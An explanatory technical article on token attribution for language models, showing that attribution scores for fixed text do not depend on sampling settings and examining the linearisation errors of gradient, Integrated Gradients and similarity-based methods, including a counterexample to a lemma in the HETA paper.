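# Why gradient and similarity scores for tokens depend on linear approximations and change with sampling settings

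## What token attribution measures and where sampling enters

Token attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the context influenced that output. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers use these scores to check, for instance, whether an answer rests on the document the user supplied or on something else in the prompt.

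Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that existing attribution methods are unstable when someone changes the settings that control how a model samples text. Whether that can be true depends on what a method scores and where in the computation the sampling settings act.

### From a prompt to a sampled token

In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods, and its tutorial uses the same prompt with a Llama 2 chat model. A tokeniser first splits the text into 18 tokens, not counting the marker for the start of the text. A single word can be split into more than one token. According to Captum, "Palm" can become "_Pal" and "m".

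The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of learned numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as a running sum. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions, a feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately, and the model adds both results to what was there before. The vectors along the way are the hidden states. At the last position, the one for "include", the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix (the unembedding matrix) and gets one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

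$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

A program then draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. In the tutorial, the model continues with "travel, golf, and hiking". The draw is the only random step in this process, which is deterministic up to and including the logits.

### The decoding settings

Between the logits and the draw, the user can intervene. Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax:

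$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens zero probability and divides all the probability among the remaining ones.

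A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. For models of this type, these include tokens in the prompt, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of language-model code. The program divides positive logits by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it. A comment in the source code of MindNLP, another such library, explains that a negative score has to be multiplied to make it lower.

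To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose there are three candidate tokens, "travel", "golf" and "hiking", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | travel | golf | hiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, nothing else | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| τ = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| repetition penalty 1.2, "golf" already in the prompt | 0.691 | 0.215 | 0.094 |

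The top line is the raw distribution, with temperature 1, no truncation and no penalty. Every other line is a processed distribution. The settings also interact. If the program applies temperature before top-p, the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at τ = 2 add up to only 0.813, so top-p at 0.9 keeps all three tokens.

Hugging Face's *Generation*, which documents a release candidate of version 5 of the library, lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature and top-p, which leave the logits unchanged. But the default for top-k is 50, unless the model's configuration file sets another value, so someone who turns on sampling and changes nothing else is often drawing from a truncated distribution. With sampling off, the library decodes greedily and temperature has no effect. A repetition penalty can still change the output. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a small model greedily continues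 "I'm not going to" and starts repeating itself, but with a penalty of 1.1 it produces a different sentence.

### Three kinds of score, and two ways to judge them

A gradient score uses the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding, which measures how fast the output would change for a tiny change in the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues give two common versions, the length of the gradient vector and its dot product with the embedding (gradient × input).

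A similarity score compares vectors for context tokens with vectors for output tokens. Pramanik and colleagues describe one method that matches the hidden states of answer tokens to those of context tokens by cosine similarity, and another that applies the model's output matrix to hidden states.

An ablation score measures what happens when a token goes missing. Miglani and colleagues define it as

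$$\phi_i = f(X) - f(X_{D\setminus\{i\}})$$

where $f$ is the output of interest, $X$ the full input and $X_{D\setminus\{i\}}$ the input with feature $i$ swapped for some reference value. The reference may be an empty string or a plausible substitute, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast".

Stability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Stability is how little a score changes under a stated kind of change, such as a new temperature or a paraphrase. Faithfulness is how well the score reflects the token's actual effect on the output. Evidence of stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every token a score of 1 would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Some instability is also correct, because a faithful method's scores must change if a paraphrase makes the model rely on a different word.

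### A score needs a target

None of the three formulas defines "the output." A language model produces a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so an attribution method needs a target, which is the specific quantity it explains. Common targets are the logit of one token, the log-probability of one token, and the whole distribution.

These are different quantities, and they can disagree about the same word. Take the invented logits again (2, 1 and 0) and suppose that deleting "lawyer" from the prompt changes them to 0 for "travel", 0.5 for "golf" and 0 for "hiking". With the logit of "golf" as the target, "lawyer" scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so it seems to favour golf. But "lawyer" helps "travel" much more, and probabilities are a competition. The log-probability of a token $w$ is

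$$\log p(w) = z_w - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u)$$

and the second term contains everybody else's logits. The probability of "golf" is 0.245 with "lawyer" in the prompt and 0.452 without it, which gives a log-probability score of about −0.61. The sign has flipped. A whole-distribution target has no sign to flip. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part, and between the distributions with and without "lawyer" it comes to about 0.34. That number records that "lawyer" matters and is silent on which candidates it helps.

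Researchers use all of these. Ferrando and colleagues report logits and probabilities as the common targets for gradients. According to *LLM Attribution Classes*, Captum's reference pages, the library's methods that ablate text use either the probability or the log-probability, and default to the log-probability. Miglani and colleagues also allow a custom function of the logits, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution. HETA combines targets, with one term that measures the curvature of the next token's log-probability and another that is a KL divergence over the whole distribution.

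The choice of target token matters at least as much as the choice of scale. Miglani and colleagues scored the Dave prompt against the fixed continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. With the same prompt, model and method, "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking.

### Why fixed text gives fixed scores

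A deterministic attribution method gives identical scores at every decoding setting if the context and target token are fixed and the analyst rescores the text. Rescoring means feeding the text back through the model and reading the raw probabilities without sampling.

In this section, $c$ is the context, $w$ is the target token and $s$ denotes the decoding settings. The model computes the logits $z(c)$ from the context and its own weights. The generation code then computes processed logits $g_s(z(c), c)$ and draws a token from their softmax. The function $g_s$ also takes $c$ as an input because the repetition penalty depends on the context. The settings $s$ first enter the computation in $g_s$.

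1. Rescoring reads $z_w(c)$, or $\log p(w \mid c)$, or the whole raw distribution. Each is a function of $z(c)$ alone, so none contains $s$.
2. Hidden states and attention weights come before the logits in the computation, so they do not contain $s$ either.
3. A function that does not contain $s$ has derivatives that do not contain $s$. This covers gradients and also second derivatives.
4. Ablation runs the model on an edited context $c'$. The analyst's editing rule determines $c'$ from $c$, and steps 1 to 3 apply to $c'$ unchanged.
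5. A deterministic method combines these quantities by a fixed recipe. Its result cannot depend on $s$.

For a target text $y$ of several tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the quantity being attributed is the sum of $\log p(y_j \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$ over $j$, and the argument holds for each term. The sampling settings may well have influenced which $y$ was generated, but once $y$ is fixed, how it was produced does not affect the attribution.

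The argument holds regardless of how good the method is. A gradient may be a very poor linear approximation to the model, but it will be equally poor at τ = 0.2 and τ = 2. Linearisation errors make scores less faithful, but they cannot by themselves make a score depend on temperature.

Captum can rescore a target one token at a time, as in real generation, or in a single pass. According to its reference pages, the two methods may produce slightly different logits because of mechanisms such as caching. Calling results identical therefore assumes that the analyst runs the computation the same way each time.

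Common software distinguishes the input of $g_s$ from its output. Hugging Face's library can return the unprocessed values as `logits` and the processed ones as `scores`. Version 1 of vLLM, an engine for running language models at scale, returns raw log-probabilities by default, computed before temperature or penalties are applied, and can also return processed ones.

### How scores can vary all the same

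When the model and the way it is run are fixed, a token's score depends only on the text, the target and any random numbers the attribution method uses. Sampling settings can therefore change the score only by changing at least one of these three.

Sampling settings can change the text being explained, and attribution libraries make it easy to do this without noticing. In Captum, the user may pass a target text to the attribution function. If the user passes none, the model generates one, by default greedily and up to 25 tokens, and the user can set the temperature and top-p. Captum uses these values only when it generates the target, so they don't affect the scores for a text the user supplies. The tutorial includes an example with a supplied target. After the model has written "travel, golf, and hiking", Captum scores the prompt against "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his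 family" instead. The tutorial describes this target as the model's earlier output, although the model wrote something different in the run shown. The code still works because any string can be a target.

If an analyst samples many continuations $y$ at setting $s$ and averages the scores for context token $i$, the average is

$$\bar{A}_i(s) = \sum_y P_s(y)\, A_i(y)$$

where $P_s(y)$ is the probability of generating $y$ and $A_i(y)$ is the raw score of token $i$ for that text. Only the weights $P_s(y)$ depend on the settings. A change in $\bar{A}_i$ then means that the model is writing different things, and it would be odd to hold that against the attribution method. Differences also build up along a text, since each sampled token joins the context for the next one.

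The analyst can also take the target from the processed distribution. The text stays the same, but the function being explained now includes $g_s$. In the "lawyer" example, the log-probability score for "golf" was −0.61 on the raw distribution, and the same calculation gives −0.24 at τ = 2. Gradients of processed log-probabilities also depend on temperature. This variation is real, and an analyst who wants to explain the sampler together with the model may want it. An analyst can also introduce it by accident. vLLM lists its default of returning raw log-probabilities among the changes from the previous version, so the same script may have used a different quantity before the upgrade.

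Finally, the attribution method itself may use random numbers. Miglani and colleagues describe Shapley value sampling, which adds features in randomly chosen orders, and LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly perturbed copies of the input. Captum can also pick replacement words at random, and its tutorial averages over three trials when it does. Pramanik and colleagues estimate HETA's curvature term with vectors of random signs. Such scores differ between runs even at the same temperature, so an analyst needs to know the size of that variation before interpreting a difference between two temperatures. Fixing the random seed removes this source of variation, and averaging over more draws reduces it.

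## How gradient scores linearise the model

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Let $X$ be all the embeddings in the context, and let $f(X)$ be the target, for instance the raw log-probability of "golf" after the Dave prompt. The gradient $\nabla_i f(X)$ is the vector of the $d$ derivatives of $f$ with respect to the entries of $x_i$. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for every token in the context.

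Both common versions of the score reduce these $d$ numbers to one. The length, $\|\nabla_i f(X)\|$, has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a token that favours "golf" from one that counts against it. Gradient × input, $\nabla_i f(X) \cdot x_i$, does have a sign. The product comes from linear models, where multiplying a feature's coefficient by the feature's value gives exactly what that feature adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the gradient a natural analogue of the coefficients for a deep network. But a deep network is not linear, so treating it as linear produces an error, which has an exact formula.

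### The linear estimate and its error

Suppose the analyst changes the embeddings by a step $\Delta$. If $f$ has continuous second derivatives along the straight line from $X$ to $X + \Delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(X + \Delta) = f(X) + \nabla f(X)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\xi$ is some point on that line. The linearisation consists of $f(X) + \nabla f(X)^\top \Delta$. Its error is the remaining term, half the quadratic form of the Hessian. The equation is exact, but the theorem does not tell anyone where on the line $\xi$ lies.

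Setting the embedding of token $i$ to zero is the step $-x_i$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$f(X) - f(X_{x_i = 0}) = \nabla_i f(X) \cdot x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_i^\top H_{ii}(\xi)\, x_i$$

with $H_{ii}$ for the part of the Hessian that belongs to token $i$. Gradient × input is therefore a linear estimate of an ablation score, with the zero vector as the reference value.

Researchers accept an estimate because it takes less computation than direct testing. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expansion to estimate what happens when a researcher replaces one internal component of a model, such as a neuron at one position, with its value on a different prompt. Testing each replacement directly takes one forward pass, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion such neurons to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The linear estimate covers all of them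 with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings, both equal to 1, and let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, a crude model of two words that only have an effect together. The gradient is (1, 1), so gradient × input gives each token a score of 1, and the linear estimate for removing both is a drop of 2. The output actually drops by 1, from 1 to 0. Half the quadratic form for the step (−1, −1) is 1, which equals the excess in the linear estimate. The estimate is correct for removing either token alone, because the function is linear in each variable separately, so the error for removing both comes entirely from their interaction.

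Derivatives describe very small steps, but the vocabulary supplies only a finite set of embeddings, so a prompt cannot contain a slightly weaker version of "lawyer". Strictly speaking, deleting a token is not a step in embedding space, because the text gets shorter and the later tokens move up. To apply the formula, the analyst has to put a substitute in the slot. Pramanik and colleagues list a zeroed embedding, an average embedding and a learned placeholder. All of these move the embedding the whole distance from the word to its substitute. If the curvature stayed constant, a step ten times as long would have a linear term ten times as large and an error a hundred times as large. Over a long step the curvature is unlikely to stay constant, so $H(\xi)$ may describe a part of the function that is very different from the neighbourhood of $X$.

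### Lemma A2.1 of the HETA paper

Pramanik and colleagues use this remainder to argue that an attribution method needs second derivatives. Their Lemma A2.1 concerns a set $R$ of masked tokens. It takes the gradient at the masked input $X_{\setminus R}$ and predicts the target for the full input, so $\Delta = X - X_{\setminus R}$. The error of the prediction is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \left| \Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta \right|$$

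which is correct, being Taylor's theorem again. Ordinary gradient × input takes the gradient at the full input instead. A remark after the lemma notes that the analogous result holds there, with a different intermediate point.

The lemma's upper bound is also correct. The error is at most $\frac{1}{2}\|H(\xi)\|_{\text{op}}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\|H(\xi)\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest absolute value among the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

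The lower bound carries the argument for second derivatives, and it is false. According to the lemma, if every eigenvalue of $H(\xi)$ has an absolute value of at least $\mu > 0$, then

$$\mathcal{L} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mu\, \|\Delta\|^2$$

The lemma fails for $g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2}(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$ and a step of (1, 1) from the origin. The Hessian is diag(1, −1) everywhere, so $\mu = 1$ and the lemma implies an error of at least 1. But the gradient at the origin is zero, so the linear estimate of the change is zero. The actual change is also zero, since $g(0, 0) = g(1, 1) = 0$, so the estimate has no error.

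The mistake is in one line of the proof. With $\lambda_j$ for the eigenvalues and $y_j$ for the components of the step along their directions, the proof claims that

$$\Big| \sum_j \lambda_j y_j^2 \Big| \geq \min_j |\lambda_j| \sum_j y_j^2$$

The left side sums the terms before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The inequality is guaranteed to hold only if all eigenvalues have the same sign.

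There is little reason to expect a language model's log-probability to be strongly concave, with downward curvature of at least some $\mu > 0$ in every direction. The log-probability is concave in the logits, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so one eigenvalue of its Hessian is exactly zero and no positive $\mu$ exists. The layers between the embeddings and the logits add further curvature, which need not have a single sign.

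According to a second remark after the lemma, the error may be small "in flat or sign-cancelling directions". This is true, but it contradicts the lemma as stated, since the example above meets the lemma's condition with $\mu = 1$. Strong curvature can cause a large error in a linear estimate, but it does not always do so.

HETA's curvature term would not necessarily correct any error in the linear approximation. The remainder has a sign and includes interactions between tokens. The formula in the main text uses only second derivatives within a single token, because it multiplies the Hessian by a vector of random signs in token $i$'s slot and keeps only the part of the result in that same slot. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, these derivatives are zero for both tokens, although the whole error came from second derivatives. The paper's appendix gives a different definition, over complete rows of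 the Hessian, which would include the interactions.

### A flat region has no curvature either

In appendix A1, Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the weakness of gradients with a single ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At (0, 0) the ReLU receives −2 and returns 0. Small changes to either input leave the output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and every gradient score is zero. But moving to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1, so the inputs can affect the output even where their gradient scores are zero.

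The appendix uses this example to motivate scores based on the Hessian, among other signals, but the Hessian at (0, 0) is also zero, so a curvature score computed there would miss the influence too. The Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, where the slope jumps and no second derivative exists. Detecting the influence requires taking the step and looking at the output, so the example supports finite perturbations such as HETA's masking term.

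For the same function, a gradient score can also overestimate an input's effect. At (2.1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so gradient × input gives $x_1$ a score of 2.1. This is 21 times the actual change, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.1. The function goes flat almost immediately as $x_1$ decreases, and the gradient at (2.1, 0) doesn't reflect that.

Smoothing the corner changes little. The main text of the HETA paper uses softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, whose slope is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and whose second derivative is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always smaller than the slope. At $z = -10$, the slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045. Moving from there to $z = 2$ raises the output to 2.13, but an estimate that uses the slope and curvature at $z = -10$ predicts a rise of only about 0.004. Taylor's theorem still holds, because its remainder uses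 the curvature at $\xi$, a point between the two values of $z$, whereas HETA measures curvature at the input.

Curvature at the input helps for some functions. At the top of a hill, the gradient is zero but the Hessian is not, so a curvature score captures influence that a gradient score misses. On a plateau, both are zero, so the curvature score misses the influence too.

### Saturated attention

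Attention is a place where transformers have plateaus of this sort. At each position, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position up to that point, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then mixes the value vectors from those positions in these proportions. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid. The weight on that position is

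$$a = \sigma(s - c)$$

where $s$ is the position's own score and $c$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all the other positions. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $a(1 - a)$, which is close to zero when $a$ is close to either 0 or 1.

Suppose that replacing a key lowers its score by 10. How well a linear estimate does depends entirely on where the score started.

| Change in $s - c$ | Weight before | Weight after | True change | Linear estimate | Estimate with curvature at the start |
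|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to −3 | 0.999 | 0.047 | −0.952 | −0.009 | −0.055 |
| 0 to −10 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −2.500 | −2.500 |

At a starting value of 7, the head attends almost wholly to one position, and the replacement moves its attention elsewhere. The linear estimate is about a hundredth of the actual change, and including the second derivative still leaves it about 17 times too small. At a starting value of 0, the linear estimate is five times too large and implies an attention weight of −2, which is impossible.

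When a head's attention is saturated, gradients still flow through the value vector at the chosen position, because the head's output includes that vector multiplied by an attention weight $a$ close to 1. Almost no gradient flows through the queries and keys. A gradient score can therefore reflect what the head copies from a token but not why the head attended to that token. An earlier word that matters only because it affects where the head attends may score close to zero.

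Kramár and colleagues found many underrated keys and queries of this kind in Pythia-12B, an open language model. To correct the estimates, they recompute the attention softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and linearise only the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. They also describe an unrelated way for linear estimates to miss an important component. The component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by a tenth gives −9.9 and a total of +0.1, which is ten times too small. To disrupt such cancellations, they set the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

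The softmax at the output saturates too. The derivative of $\log p(w)$ with respect to the logit $z_w$ is $1 - p(w)$, so at a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01. Using the logit itself as the target removes this factor. In *GRAINS*, a method for steering models towards preferred answers, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) argue against plain gradients partly because the gradient can shrink when a model is confident, even for a token that is critical to the decision. A low temperature can saturate a processed distribution in the same way.

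### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. Their example is the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $X'$ that stands for the absence of information, and collects gradients along the straight line between the two. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the target changes along the line at the rate

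$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(X' + \alpha(X - X')) = \sum_i \nabla_i f(X' + \alpha(X - X')) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one token. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives that token's score:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_i f(X' + \alpha(X - X'))\, d\alpha$$

Integrating the left-hand side gives the total change in $f$, so

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(X) - f(X')$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A token's score is its displacement times the average slope along the line, whereas gradient × input uses the slope at the end. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the true change. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), each token gets 0.5, so the scores add up to the true change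 of 1, while the gradient × input scores added up to 2.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over finitely many points. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient calls, and Nguyen and colleagues use five steps in their language-model experiments. With points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the one-variable example gives 0.8 instead of 1. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(X) - f(X')$ shows this error, and using more points reduces it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that networks with ReLU or max functions may not have a continuous gradient, which the definition of such methods relies on. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), every point on the line between them lies on a sharp corner of the function, where the gradient does not exist.

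#### The choice of baseline

Completeness fixes what the scores add up to, and the baseline is part of that sum. Pramanik and colleagues return to ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 2$) at (0, 0) and choose (−1, −1) as the baseline. The whole line lies in the flat region, so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs zero. They call this a failure. But the output is 0 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so there is no difference to explain, and zero is a correct answer to the question that this baseline poses. Other baselines give other answers for the same function and input:

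| Baseline | Change in output from baseline to input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 2.1) | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) suggest the zero embedding, and Nguyen and colleagues give a zero or masked embedding as examples. A model given a row of zero vectors still produces some distribution over the next token, so this baseline is not inherently neutral. The 2017 paper advises picking a baseline where the prediction is near zero, which makes sense for a probability. But a log-probability near zero means that the model is almost certain of the target, so an analyst who applied the same advice to log-probabilities would choose the opposite of a neutral baseline.

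Averaging the scores over many baselines makes them less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the distribution from which the baselines are drawn. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) shows that the averaged scores add up to the difference between the target at the input and its average over the baselines.

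#### The choice of path

The straight line is also a choice. Any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores with the same total, because the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the total depend only on the function's values at the endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller, so it gets the entire change of 1 and $x_2$ gets nothing. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then $x_2$ to 3 gives all the credit to $x_2$, since the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves. Raising $x_2$ first gives all the credit to $x_1$. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

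The argument for using a straight line is based on symmetry. If two variables play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get the same score. The straight line is the only single path that ensures this. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), other paths keep the remaining properties, including completeness, and may lose only symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that the straight line is no longer the only option if averages over several paths are allowed, because these can also be symmetric. Symmetry is a reasonable requirement, but it concerns fairness between inputs, not how the model behaves when a token is missing.

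Integrated Gradients can overcome saturation near the input if its path also crosses a region where the output changes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) questions whether gradients from those steep regions dominate the total, since the flat region around the input also contributes to the integral. With text, the points between a zero vector and a word's embedding are generally not embeddings of any word, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs it never receives in use. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to Shapley values, which mix parts of the input with parts of the baseline, but the objection also applies to the straight path used by Integrated Gradients, their own method.

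Completeness also does not constrain the model's behaviour away from the path. ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 2$) is zero everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives it the same scores as a function that always returns zero, even though the two functions differ at (2.1, 0). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear, which here means that a feature with no interactions gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP both qualify. For moderately rich classes of models, without strong assumptions about the data or the way the model learned, there is no guarantee that someone using these scores can do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave on changed inputs. The scores may still be useful for a particular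 language model, but experiments have to show this because completeness alone does not guarantee it.

### Linear mappings that are exact at one input

A language model's computation can be written as a linear system with almost no error. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for several open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

The method uses the fact that many operations in these models have the form $A(x) \cdot x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. In attention, the weights depend on the input and multiply value vectors that are linear in it. A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its own size. The activation function Swish is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every $A(x)$ at the value it took during that run, and differentiates what is left. The result is one matrix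 $J_i^+$ per token, which he calls the detached Jacobian (a Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of several outputs). Together these matrices reproduce the final vector $y$ from which the model computes its logits:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was around $10^{-6}$ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Golden's revised version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision.

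Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input can give a result far from the output, as a normalisation layer shows. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add for numerical safety, doubling the layer's input leaves its output unchanged. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives zero, whatever the layer's output. With the divisor frozen, the same multiplication gives the output exactly.

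A matrix can reproduce the model's output at one input without predicting its output at others. For any nonzero vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly, but it contains no information about how the output would respond to a change in $x$. Golden's matrices are not arbitrary in this way, because they come from the model's own operations. But their exactness at the prompt does not show that they predict the model's output for other inputs.

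Swish, $x\sigma(x)$, shows how freezing the sigmoid differs from taking a tangent. Freezing $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ gives the line $0.881x$, which matches Swish's value of 1.762 at $x = 2$. At $x = 1$, Swish is 0.731, the frozen line gives 0.881, and the tangent taken at $x = 2$ gives 0.671, which is closer. The frozen line matches Swish at $x = 2$ and at the origin, but its slope is wrong almost everywhere, whereas the tangent has the right slope for small changes around $x = 2$.

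In the revised version, Golden calls the mapping "pointwise" linear and explains that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away, because the function is so strongly curved. He adds that this matters less for language models, since real inputs only occupy the separate points that correspond to tokens. That is a fair defence if the aim is to interpret one prediction. In his pilot tests of steering, a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests that the matrices carry some meaning from one prompt to another. But the discreteness of text makes it harder to predict the effect of removing a token, because even the smallest possible change is a jump to another point with its own matrices.

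In the frozen system, removing token $i$ subtracts $J_i^+ x_i$ and leaves all attention weights unchanged. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with values 4 and 2, so its output is 3. If an analyst blocks attention to the first token, the frozen system predicts an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the actual model, the softmax shifts all the weight to the remaining token, and the output is 2.

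## How similarity scores rely on a linear readout

Pramanik and colleagues write that most attribution techniques rely on linear approximations. This is true of gradient scores by construction, but researchers use the name "similarity score" for procedures that have little in common. Hidden-state matching compares vectors inside the language model, embedding similarity compares vectors from a separate model, and the logit lens multiplies hidden states by the language model's output matrix. The claim fits the logit lens best, because it is the only one of the three that estimates the model's output.

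### Matching hidden states

A model that answers questions about a document often copies phrases from it and joins them with words of its own. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, trace the copied phrases to their source:

1. Join the document, the question and the finished answer into one text, and run the model on it once.
2. Take every token's hidden state at one chosen layer.
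3. Compute the cosine similarity between each answer token and each document token. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so only their directions matter. If an answer token's highest similarity exceeds a threshold θ, count it as copied.
4. For a copied span, average the hidden states of its tokens.
5. Find the document tokens most similar to this average (the anchors).
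6. Average the hidden states over windows of text around each anchor, and return the window most similar to the span.

The first step is a form of rescoring, so for a fixed answer the result does not depend on the decoding settings.

Phukan and colleagues measured how often this procedure found the right passage on two datasets. QuoteSum has about 3 passages per question, and Verifiability-granular has about 69.

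| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-granular |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching (Mistral 7B) | 89.95% | 77.71% |
| GPT-4, asked to name the passage | 90.59% | 62.11% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 75.72% | 68.20% |
| GTR (separate embedding model) | 72.57% | 53.15% |

Four language-processing practitioners averaged 92.04% on Verifiability-granular. The method does well for something that needs no training and only one run of the model.

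Much of this success comes from matching strings. On the QuoteSum training set, the larger models were most accurate at layer 0, where the vectors depend only on which token is present because no attention has taken place yet. Phukan and colleagues left that layer out of their final results because it favours exact matches. Later layers helped the method choose between several occurrences of the same phrase, while early layers did worse than random choice.

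Both datasets annotate only text copied word for word. In a further test, GPT-4 reworded the QuoteSum answers but left names and other entities unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points for every method, including keyword search, and Phukan and colleagues concluded that the test was too easy to add much. Pramanik and colleagues' objection that the method isn't robust to paraphrase is therefore plausible, but this test neither confirms nor refutes it.

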